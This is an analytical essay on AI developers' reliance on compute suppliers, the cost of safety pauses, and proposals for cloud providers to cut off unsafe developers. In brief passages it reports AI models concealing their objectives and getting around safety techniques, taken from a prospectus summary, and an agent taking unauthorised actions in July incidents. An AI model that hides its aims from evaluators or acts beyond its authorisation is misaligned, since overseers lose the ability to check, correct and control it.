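Suppliers can share a power grid too. PJM manages the grid that serves both Amazon's Indiana campus and northern Virginia, where several cloud companies have data centres. One grid emergency could therefore reduce a developer's capacity at two suppliers. To assess this risk, a developer should count the grids and regions it depends on rather than the number of contracts it holds.

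Political opposition can also affect several projects at once. 凤凰网's *Anthropic招股书自曝五大风险* (2026) reports a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that opponents of data centres are coordinating across jurisdictions, and that the company's high profile could make its projects targets. Having projects in several states protects Anthropic less against a campaign aimed at the company than against opposition from a single county.

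A government has the widest reach. The June order against Fable 5 bound Anthropic itself, so using a foreign cloud company would not have helped. Spreading contracts across cloud companies did reduce the danger from Hegseth's February order, since he would have had to make several powerful companies comply. If one small cloud company had supplied all of Anthropic's compute, a threat to that company's government contracts might have been enough to cut off the supply.

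Using suppliers in several countries helps mainly when a government acts against a site or a supplier, and does little when it acts against a developer based on its own territory. A developer that is based outside the US and owns its machines is less exposed to US action, because the US could stop it from buying new chips but would have trouble shutting down the ones it already has.

### Small developers and large ones

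A start-up that rents 500 chips from one cloud company can lose all its compute in a day. It probably has standard contract terms, little cash and no backup supplier, and it might not be able to afford a lawsuit.

A start-up needs far fewer machines. Another provider could plausibly find it 500 chips within days in a market with unsold servers, whereas SpaceX's June prospectus covered about 325,000 chips for Anthropic. The start-up can also keep the same type of chip, which avoids most of the software rewriting. Its recovery depends on whether other companies will take it as a customer. Parler was small enough to move quickly, yet it stayed offline for five weeks, partly because suppliers refused to deal with it.

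The largest developers, by contrast, are unlikely to lose all their compute because of one company's decision, and their contracts can give them months of warning. But they can't replace a big supplier from the spare machines on the market, so they would have to choose between research and serving users with the compute they had left. Anthropic would face this choice if SpaceX stopped supplying it in spring 2027.

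A small developer can prepare cheaply by keeping a current copy of its weights and code with another company, opening an account there and occasionally running the model on a few rented machines. A trial run of a few hours would reveal missing files, expired passwords or dependence on one provider's software. Parler discovered that last problem only after it had gone offline.

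## Does dependence on suppliers make it harder to slow down for safety?

A supplier can take away machines that a developer needs, and it may also charge for machines the developer has decided not to use. Anthropic would still owe its largest suppliers minimum payments if it stopped work on a model for safety reasons. The leading developers publish frontier safety policies, which set out the safeguards they must have before training or releasing more capable models. Anthropic's policy once included a firm promise to stop.

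### What developers have promised about stopping

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not meet its own safety standards in time. According to Tech Trenches' critical essay *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, this was the only brake in the document. A year later, Anthropic added an exception under which it might lower its required safeguards if a rival reached the same level of capability without equivalent ones.

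In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, telling *TIME* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research institute GovAI, points out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. Anthropic also promised to match rivals' safeguards if they worked better and cost about the same. GovAI nonetheless describes its initial reaction as "rather negative".

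Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore lists one set of safeguards that it expects to achieve whatever its rivals do, and another that it thinks the whole industry needs but "cannot commit" to following alone.

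This is a good argument against a long pause by one company, but a weaker one against a short pause or a pause by a company with a clear lead. Anthropic partly accepts the point about a clear lead. *TIME* reported in February that, under the new policy, Anthropic also promises to delay development if its leaders believe both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. That condition may rarely be met, because chief executive Dario Amodei thinks the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart.

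The change in policy mattered within months. In November 2026 Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its own research (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Under the 2025 version of the policy, a similar threshold required security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves from stealing the model's weights, and Anthropic would have had to pause if it could not provide that security. The current version recommends that level of security for the industry, while Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work and outside review of its risk reports.

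OpenAI can also relax its safeguards in response to a rival. Its Preparedness Framework of December 2023 barred further development of any model that OpenAI still rated a critical risk after adding safeguards. The April 2025 version requires safeguards before the release of a highly capable model and, at the critical level, during development too. OpenAI may relax these requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards, but it must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival.

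Google DeepMind promised in May 2024 that if a model approached a dangerous capability before safeguards were ready, it would pause further development or release, or add other protections such as more precise tests. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework says the company's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

The developers justify these conditions by pointing to rivals, not to their bills. But a developer that slowed down could lose customers to a rival that kept going, and it pays its bills with money from those customers.

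### What a pause would cost Anthropic

If Anthropic left all its SpaceX machines idle for six months, it would pay about $18.6 billion at the full fee of about $3.1 billion a month. That is more than its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If it could give 90 days' notice on the first day of the pause, it would pay about $9.3 billion. Neither company can give notice until early 2027, so the same pause would cost more if it began before then.

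The right to end the contract that makes SpaceX an unreliable supplier also lets Anthropic stop paying. But if Anthropic gave notice, it would lose the machines and have to find hundreds of thousands of chips again after a six-month pause. Keeping the machines so that it could resume would cost roughly the $9.3 billion it would save by leaving. The exit clause is therefore more useful to a developer that wants to shrink permanently than to one that wants to pause, fix a problem and resume.

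Anthropic cannot leave its other big suppliers so easily. About $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year to September 2027, or roughly $35 billion in six months if spread evenly. It could afford those payments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put its cash at $131 billion in October, before it raised about $81 billion more by listing its shares.

These figures apply only if the machines stand idle, and in most pauses they would not. If Anthropic stopped training its next model, it could use many of the chips to serve its existing models. There would be enough demand, since most companies that used Claude reported in November that usage limits had recently slowed or blocked their work. A pause in training could even increase Anthropic's revenue for a few months.

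Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. If half of that went on research, as Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI in 2025, six weeks of research compute cost about $2.3 billion. That is a rough upper limit on what a six-week pause would waste. The actual waste would be far smaller, because the main training run uses only part of the research machines and staff could run experiments on the rest.

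The pressure is much greater when a developer has to withdraw a model already on sale, because revenue falls at once while the bills stay the same. Older models can recover some of that revenue, as they did in June when Fable 5 was offline, but only from customers who accept a weaker product.

| Decision | What the machines do meanwhile | Rough cost to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Delay training the next model by six weeks | Run experiments and serve existing models | Well under $2.3 billion in wasted compute |
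| Leave the SpaceX machines idle for six months | Nothing | $18.6 billion |
| Give SpaceX 90 days' notice on the first day of a pause | Stand idle, then go back to SpaceX | $9.3 billion, and the loss of the machines |
| Withdraw a model that earns half of revenue, for three months | Serve older models to customers who stay | Up to $8.5 billion in lost sales |

The table leaves out what happens after a long pause. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $68 billion, slightly less than the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year to September 2027. It also has other costs, so it has to grow quickly or spend its savings, and much of its growth comes from new models. If Anthropic stopped training for a year while OpenAI and Google released better models, customers could leave at any time, and Anthropic would still owe its suppliers. Its compute contracts therefore make a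 year-long pause very dangerous, although a pause of a few weeks would cost little.

Suppliers have little reason to object to a short pause, because they receive the minimum payments anyway. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Claude, so they would lose some revenue if Anthropic withheld a new model.

A developer that owns its chips has already paid for most of them, so it too has a reason to keep using them. But it can find other uses for them more easily. Google can give DeepMind's machines to its cloud customers, and SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 after moving its own training elsewhere. A start-up that rents by the hour can slow down even more easily, because it can switch its machines off and stop paying the same day. Slowing down is hardest for a developer that has signed up for years of capacity and has little cash.

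### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures may slow its progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). As a recent example, it said it had delayed the main training of a new model for more than a month to better protect the weights from theft.

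Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic warned that the directors' duty to balance these interests may conflict with its financial performance and reduce the value of its shares. Such warnings protect a company against lawsuits, so they are weak evidence of what it would do. But they would make it harder for a shareholder to complain that a pause came as a surprise.

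The prospectus also gives reasons a developer might need to stop. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Anthropic warned that its ability to measure how well a model's behaviour matches its intentions "may decline as a result". A developer in that position might lack clear evidence of danger when deciding whether to pause, and what it would lose by pausing would then weigh more heavily.

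Mowshowitz, a blogger who has followed Anthropic closely for years, thinks the company played down to investors both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his reading, Anthropic's business plan depends on AI that speeds up the development of better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. He also concluded that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic announced that it had unilaterally delayed a model, which shows that he was partly wrong, at least about short delays.

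Anthropic's founders and the trust that chooses most of its directors can protect a decision to slow down for safety from impatient shareholders. Since April, according to Anthropic, the trust has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports. But voting control doesn't reduce the company's bills. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, argues that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Anthropic listed only on 19 November, so nobody has seen this tested yet.

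### The proposal for a joint slowdown

In June 2026, a few days after filing confidentially to list its shares, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from "the option to slow or temporarily pause" the most advanced AI development (quoted in Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*).

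Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions. A joint pause would remove most of the commercial danger, because no rival would pull ahead while Anthropic waited. But every laboratory would still owe its suppliers, and the laboratories with the least cash would have the strongest reason to end the pause early or cheat.

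Sceptics saw Anthropic's warning as a sales pitch. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) recalled that critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, posted that the big companies were all on a "hype train", as quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The timing supports the sceptics to some extent, because Anthropic had just raised $65 billion and its president, Daniela Amodei, was telling interviewers that companies at the frontier would need access to capital. But a company that wanted only to impress investors would have had little reason to mention a pause.

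OpenAI argued the same week that democratic governments should set the rules and that no single laboratory should decide the pace of AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This is a reasonable view of who should decide, but it also lets a company continue development until governments act.

### The delays of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work in 2026. Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, it was the second leading laboratory to disclose such a pause, after OpenAI.

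In September, Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Anthropic committed to taking only the first of his three proposed steps without waiting for others. That step, giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, requires hardly any compute.

In November he also announced that Anthropic would start the main training of its next models in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the weights better and improve the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what people intend. This is probably the delay that Anthropic mentioned in its prospectus. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had caused the delay. Anthropic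 had also held back the general release of new frontier models until the classifiers that block misuse improved, according to Constantin, and some launches had slipped.

The halt on releases is better evidence than the training delay because it costs more. Anthropic has already paid to train a model that it is holding back, and it earns nothing from general customers for that model until release. It can keep its chips busy by selling access to its older models, but it loses some growth and perhaps some customers.

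Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving later models. Its machines can do other work during those two weeks, so little computing time is lost. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and says Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. Even if there were six more generations of Claude between the start of self-improvement and the point Häggström fears, the waiting periods would total 84 days.

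Amodei considers six weeks a long time in such a close race. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for about six months, just before ChatGPT came out, and that this had real commercial consequences. At the time, Anthropic had no product on sale and far smaller compute bills. By 2026 its purchase and lease commitments had reached about $900 billion, and its delays lasted weeks. The shorter delays fit the idea that large contracts limit how long a developer can wait, but competition with OpenAI and Google had also become much fiercer.

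In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a full stop as "infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He wants Congress to block the training or release of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Such a law would help a company that wanted to pause, because its American rivals would have to pause too.

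Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he doesn't think the industry should be allowed to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is less dismissive. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts the company and sometimes doesn't. The delays of 2026 support that view, and the amounts at stake were modest for a company earning $17 billion a quarter.

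### Compute for safety research

A developer that slows down needs to use the time well, and much of the useful work also needs compute. Safety researchers train small models to study how bad behaviour arises, test large ones for thousands of hours and examine their inner workings. They compete for machines with colleagues building the next model and with paying customers.

OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety research in July 2023, when it set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. *Fortune* reported that month, citing unnamed people, that the team never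 received close to 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly refused its requests for chips.

The promise was hard to check because OpenAI never published how much compute it had secured or how quickly the team would get its share. It also covered only a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, and none of what it acquired later. If OpenAI's compute had then grown tenfold, the team's share would have been 2% of the total.

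Outsiders have no comparable figure for 2026. Anthropic lists safety projects in its policy. According to Constantin, by late November dozens of its engineers and researchers had switched from making models more capable to safety and security, and more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were following them. Staff numbers are easier to check than promises of compute, but they don't show whether the researchers get the compute they ask for.

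Some of the researchers' computing needs would be cheap to meet. If 100 researchers each used $2,000 of computing a day, the total would be $73 million a year, or about 0.2% of what Anthropic was spending on compute and infrastructure in late 2026. Experiments that involve training a large model from scratch would cost far more.

Safety research would be at risk if a supplier such as SpaceX stopped providing compute, because customers bring in money immediately and safety research doesn't. Claude now does a growing share of Anthropic's research, including its safety research, so Anthropic can use the same chips either to serve paying customers or to check new models for hidden faults. Anthropic's published plans don't reserve a minimum amount of compute for safety research if capacity falls.

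### The limits that Anthropic kept

The strongest evidence that Anthropic can resist commercial pressure is its dispute with the Pentagon. It refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, even though it expected the government's response to cost it up to several billion dollars in 2026. But on 24 February, three days before the Pentagon's deadline, it gave up another costly promise when its new safety policy took effect without the pause commitment. There is no evidence that the two decisions were connected.

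The two promises differ in what a rival gains from them. If OpenAI accepts military work that Anthropic refuses, Anthropic loses a contract, but Claude is no worse. If OpenAI keeps training while Anthropic pauses, Claude falls behind, and Anthropic may lose customers in every industry. Anthropic could also enforce the military limits without leaving any chips idle, and its suppliers kept serving it throughout.

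The dispute is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will give up revenue and defy a government for a principle they care about, but weak evidence that they would stop training for a year with tens of billions of dollars in bills coming due. They face a smaller test soon, because Amodei has promised to extend the current delay if the security and alignment work is not good enough by January. By then, if SpaceX delivers on schedule, Anthropic will be paying it about $3.1 billion a month.

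## Should compute suppliers be required to cut off unsafe developers?

No law requires Anthropic to keep its promise to extend the training delay if its safety work is not ready. Some researchers want compute suppliers to help enforce safety rules. Cloud companies already have much of the contractual power they would need. AWS's standard terms, for instance, let it immediately suspend a customer whose use of the service poses a security risk to anyone. The proposals would require suppliers to use that power, at least when the customer is one of the few that train or run the most capable models.

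### The four roles in *Governing Through the Cloud*

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares cloud companies to airlines, which must check passengers' identities, keep records and refuse to board people in certain cases. Banks have similar duties to stop money laundering. The paper proposes four roles for any company that provides compute on the scale leading models need, including a developer that runs its own data centres.

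As a securer, the company would protect customers' model weights and data from theft. Large clouds already have guards, firewalls and regular software updates. Heim and colleagues think these defences can stop opportunistic thieves if the customer is careful too, but not state-backed hackers.

As a record keeper, a cloud provider would store basic facts about large customers, such as who rented how many chips and for how long. After an accident, investigators could use the records to trace a model to the company that trained it. Providers already keep most of this information for billing, so Heim and colleagues rate this role as highly feasible.

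As a verifier, a cloud provider would compare what customers declare with what their rented machines are doing. If a developer said it was training many small models, the provider could check whether all the developer's chips were working on one large model. It could also refuse to provide the machines until the developer showed that it had notified the government of a large training run.

Heim and colleagues propose that cloud providers act as enforcers only in some cases. A provider might refuse compute to a developer without a required licence, halt a run that grew beyond its approved size, or switch off a model that was doing harm. It could also take milder measures, such as slowing the work or reducing the number of chips.

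A cloud provider can close a customer's whole account without technical difficulty. It can't easily stop just one of several models on the customer's rented machines, because it would have to look at the customer's code or data to tell the models apart. If Amazon had wanted to stop Fable 5 on machines that Anthropic rented, it might have had to stop Anthropic's older models there as well.

### What a supplier can see

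The table follows the categories of information that Heim and colleagues collected from cloud companies' privacy policies and from interviews with providers.

| Information | What it can show | Do clouds already have it? | How a customer could hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer probably is | Yes | False details |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | The most computing the customer can have done | Yes, for billing | Very hard at one cloud, easier by splitting work among several |
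| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the chips are probably training one large model | Yes, for maintenance | Changing the program, at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | A closer estimate of the computing done | At some clouds | Changing the program, at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data, users' questions | What the model is and what it is for | No | The cloud normally can't look |

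A cloud provider can use the chips and hours on its own bills to calculate an upper limit on how much computing a customer has done. Suppose a customer rents 40,000 H100s for 90 days. Each chip does at most 990 trillion calculations a second, so together they could do about 3.1 × 10²⁶ in that time. Chips in a large training run rarely work at full speed. At 34% of the maximum, which Heim and colleagues assume in a similar calculation, the total is about 10²⁶, the level at which President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report a run.

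Working out what the chips are doing is harder. Researchers have trained software to recognise ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy from measurements of the machines. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

If a cloud provider checked 1,000 large jobs and ten of them were undeclared frontier training runs, a test with a 5% error rate would catch nine or ten of them and also flag about 50 innocent jobs, so about five out of six flags would be wrong. That is accurate enough to justify asking a customer questions, but not cutting one off. Error rates in real data centres may differ, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that no published study gives a false alarm rate for detecting training from power use.

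None of this information shows whether a model is safe. A company training a model on medical research and a company training one to break into banks could use the same chips for the same number of hours. The cloud provider also can't tell whether a developer's safeguards work, or whether a model hides its aims from the people testing it. The amount of compute used to train a model is only a rough guide to how capable it might be.

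Some newer chips, including the H100, can run work in a sealed area that the cloud company can't look into. The chip can then sign a statement, for example that a certain safety test ran on a certain model and gave a certain result. This could let a developer prove what it did without revealing its weights. The technique was still unproven for such checks in 2024. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) questions whether, even with this technique, monitoring what customers do on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially workable. Somebody would also still have to decide which test results are good enough.

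### The US proposal of January 2024

The US government came closest to giving cloud companies some of these duties in January 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities, make foreign resellers do the same, and report any deal that could let a foreigner train a large AI model useful for malicious hacking.

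Under the proposal, the Commerce Secretary could restrict or ban accounts for a foreigner with a pattern of malicious hacking, or for customers from a country where many people used American clouds for such hacking. The Commerce Department would have to investigate first. The power did not cover American customers, and Heim and colleagues noted that it could not stop a foreign customer from training a model that someone might misuse later.

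Three years earlier, 21 commenters had responded when the department first asked about identity checks. Some thought skilled hackers would get past the checks. Others expected high costs, or warned that foreign customers would move to foreign cloud providers. Commenters also reported that providers varied in what information they collected from new customers, but normally asked for an email address and a means of payment.

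The 2024 proposal was based on two executive orders. The reports on AI training came from Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks came from an order that Trump himself had signed on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office (Arnold & Porter, 2024), and he did not revoke it.

The Commerce Department does not appear to have finished its rule on identity checks for cloud customers. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists no step after the consultation closed on 29 April 2024. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still describes it as a proposal. The Trump administration could probably revive the checks without a new law.

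Congressman Josh Gottheimer has tried to make know-your-customer checks compulsory for US cloud companies. His bill, the US House of Representatives' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), would also make the companies tell the intelligence agencies about customers linked to certain foreign entities. The Commerce Department would have to ban any of those customers that used American machines for malicious hacking. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before January 2027, when a new Congress begins.

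In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to promptly shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The AI safety law he signed a year later places its requirements on developers instead of cluster operators.

### The position in December 2026

No federal law requires a cloud company to cut off an American developer because its work is unsafe. BIS's November rule on overseas data centres restricts computing for companies headquartered in China, regardless of how careful they are.

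The reported terms of the voluntary White House Accord of 29 September 2026 give companies no duties as suppliers of compute. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee. Google, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the accord, and all three supply other developers with chips or machines. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign.

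Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord could still matter to suppliers, because an outside auditor can examine things that a cloud company can't see. The six companies have until 31 December to hire auditors, according to Reuters. A cloud contract could then require the developer to share the auditor's conclusions, though no company is known to have agreed to this.

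The EU's AI Act also places its safety duties on developers. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must undergo safety evaluations (Rahman, 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). If the Commission wanted a model off the market, it would ask the developer to withdraw it. European law requires large data centres to report their energy use, but not which customers are training AI models there.

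### Why involve suppliers at all?

Regulators learn about most training runs from the developers. A cloud company could confirm or contradict those reports. Because five companies hold most of the world's AI compute, a regulator that worked with them could check most of the industry without visiting every developer.

Suppliers can also act quickly. AWS took Parler offline about a day after notifying it, without needing anyone's permission. A regulator that fines a developer may wait years for the money while the developer appeals.

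Cutting off compute would matter most against a developer that ignored the law. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June, Anthropic withdrew it within hours because it faced criminal penalties, so the government didn't need Amazon's help. A foreign developer renting American machines might ignore such an order, and thieves running a stolen model would ignore it too. Closing their accounts would stop both, at least at that cloud. The same power would add much less against the largest American developers, which have a great deal to lose by breaking the law.

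Under several newer proposals, a government body would decide whether a developer was safe enough, and the cloud provider or chip seller would only have to check a list. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that cloud providers could refuse service to firms without a licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would require them to deny large amounts of compute to anyone the authorities had not verified and approved, and would let regulators inspect the providers' records. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would restrict sales of the newest chips to developers that accept government oversight.

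### Conflicts of interest and pressure from governments

A supplier that decided for itself whether to cut off a developer would often have something to gain from doing so. SpaceX trains models that compete with Anthropic's Claude, and Musk has said SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Even if he acted in good faith, Anthropic would have reason to doubt his judgement.

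Heim and colleagues worry more that a cloud company that owns part of a developer may help it hide a violation, because the cloud company profits when the developer moves fast. Amazon has both motives, because it competes with Anthropic and owns a large stake in it. Nobody can predict which motive would prevail in a given dispute, which is a strong reason not to leave the decision to Amazon.

Fines for being too lenient would also make clouds too quick to drop customers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites as a model the $1.3 billion fine that the US Treasury imposed on TD Bank in 2024 for failing to check its customers properly. A cloud that risked a fine that large for keeping a suspicious customer, but owed at most a year's fees for wrongly dropping one, would drop the customer. Small developers would suffer most because they bring in little revenue. To prevent this,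 the fine would have to apply only to clouds that disobeyed a clear order or skipped a required check.

A government could also use the power to cut off developers for other purposes. In February, Hegseth tried to turn Anthropic's suppliers against it over a contract dispute. He failed partly because no statute let him tell Amazon whom to serve. A law requiring cloud providers to cut off unsafe developers would let a future official do this legally just by calling the developer unsafe.

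*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that controlling compute "simply is not suitable" as a general approach to domestic AI regulation. It mainly objects to monitoring built into chips, which it calls, at the very least, a government-mandated security weakness. That objection is weaker against closing accounts, which cloud providers can already do without new hardware.

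### Developers and models beyond a supplier's reach

Google, Meta and SpaceX mostly use their own machines, and Epoch AI estimates that together they had about half of the compute of the five largest developers at the end of 2025. A duty that covered only rented machines would affect OpenAI and Anthropic but not their main rivals. Heim and colleagues would treat a company's own data centres like any other supplier, but they admit that a company has little reason to report itself, so they suggest direct inspections and protection for whistleblowers. If government inspectors checked Google's data centres, the regulator would be doing the work itself, without help from an independent supplier.

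A developer could also split its work among several clouds so that no single one noticed. Heim and colleagues respond that each new generation of models generally needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the legal limit were 10²⁶ operations and the next model needed 10²⁷, the developer would have to use at least ten large clouds, and training would be slow.

Rahman is more worried about developers owning many small sites. Satellites and power records would reveal a huge data centre, but sites below the monitoring threshold would be much harder to find. Cloud providers could share records to catch customers who split their work between providers, though competition law may limit what they can tell one another.

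Models whose weights are public are even harder to control, since people can run them on many small clouds or on their own machines. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports the argument that such models have made control through the large clouds partly obsolete. It also points out that checking how people use a model threatens privacy more than checking how a company trained it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests that clouds report only unusually large amounts of model serving by customers whom the authorities do not already trust.

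The privacy objection to identity checks is weaker for training. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation considers the checks incompatible with other rules, including privacy law. Heim and colleagues reply that their proposal would check a small number of companies, while European data protection law mainly protects individuals. That is a good answer as long as the threshold stays high, but the 2024 American proposal would have covered every foreign customer, including someone renting a single server.

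### Who should make the decision?

Most of these objections are to the supplier making the decision, so the best reply is to have someone else make it. In Britain, the High Court already decides whether a website infringes copyright and can order internet providers to block it, and the providers only carry out the order. A court or an independent regulator could likewise decide whether a developer is unsafe and order suppliers to cut it off, using evidence from auditors and cloud providers' records.

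Heim and colleagues want formal rules about who may use large-scale compute, a clear division of powers between government and industry, and a process for appeals and fixing problems. They don't say who should hear the appeals. President Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), but a board he appointed would not be independent of him.

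The developer would also need notice. The EU gives developers 10 working days to respond before a model is withdrawn, which would be a reasonable starting point except in emergencies. In those cases, the cloud provider could freeze the machines for a few days while a judge looked at the evidence. The provider should also have to preserve the weights and let the developer retrieve them if it won its case.

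A court could accept weaker evidence for halting a training run than for cutting off a model in use, because wrongly halting training does less immediate harm.

The case for requiring clouds to identify their largest customers and keep records is strong, because they already have most of the information and a mistake does little harm. The case for mandatory cutoffs is good only if an independent body gives the order. Even then, judges may defer to a government that cites national security, as the D.C. Circuit did over Claude in September. The law would need to define "unsafe" in terms a court could check, such as failing a specified test or training without a licence, so that an official could not simply declare a developer unsafe.
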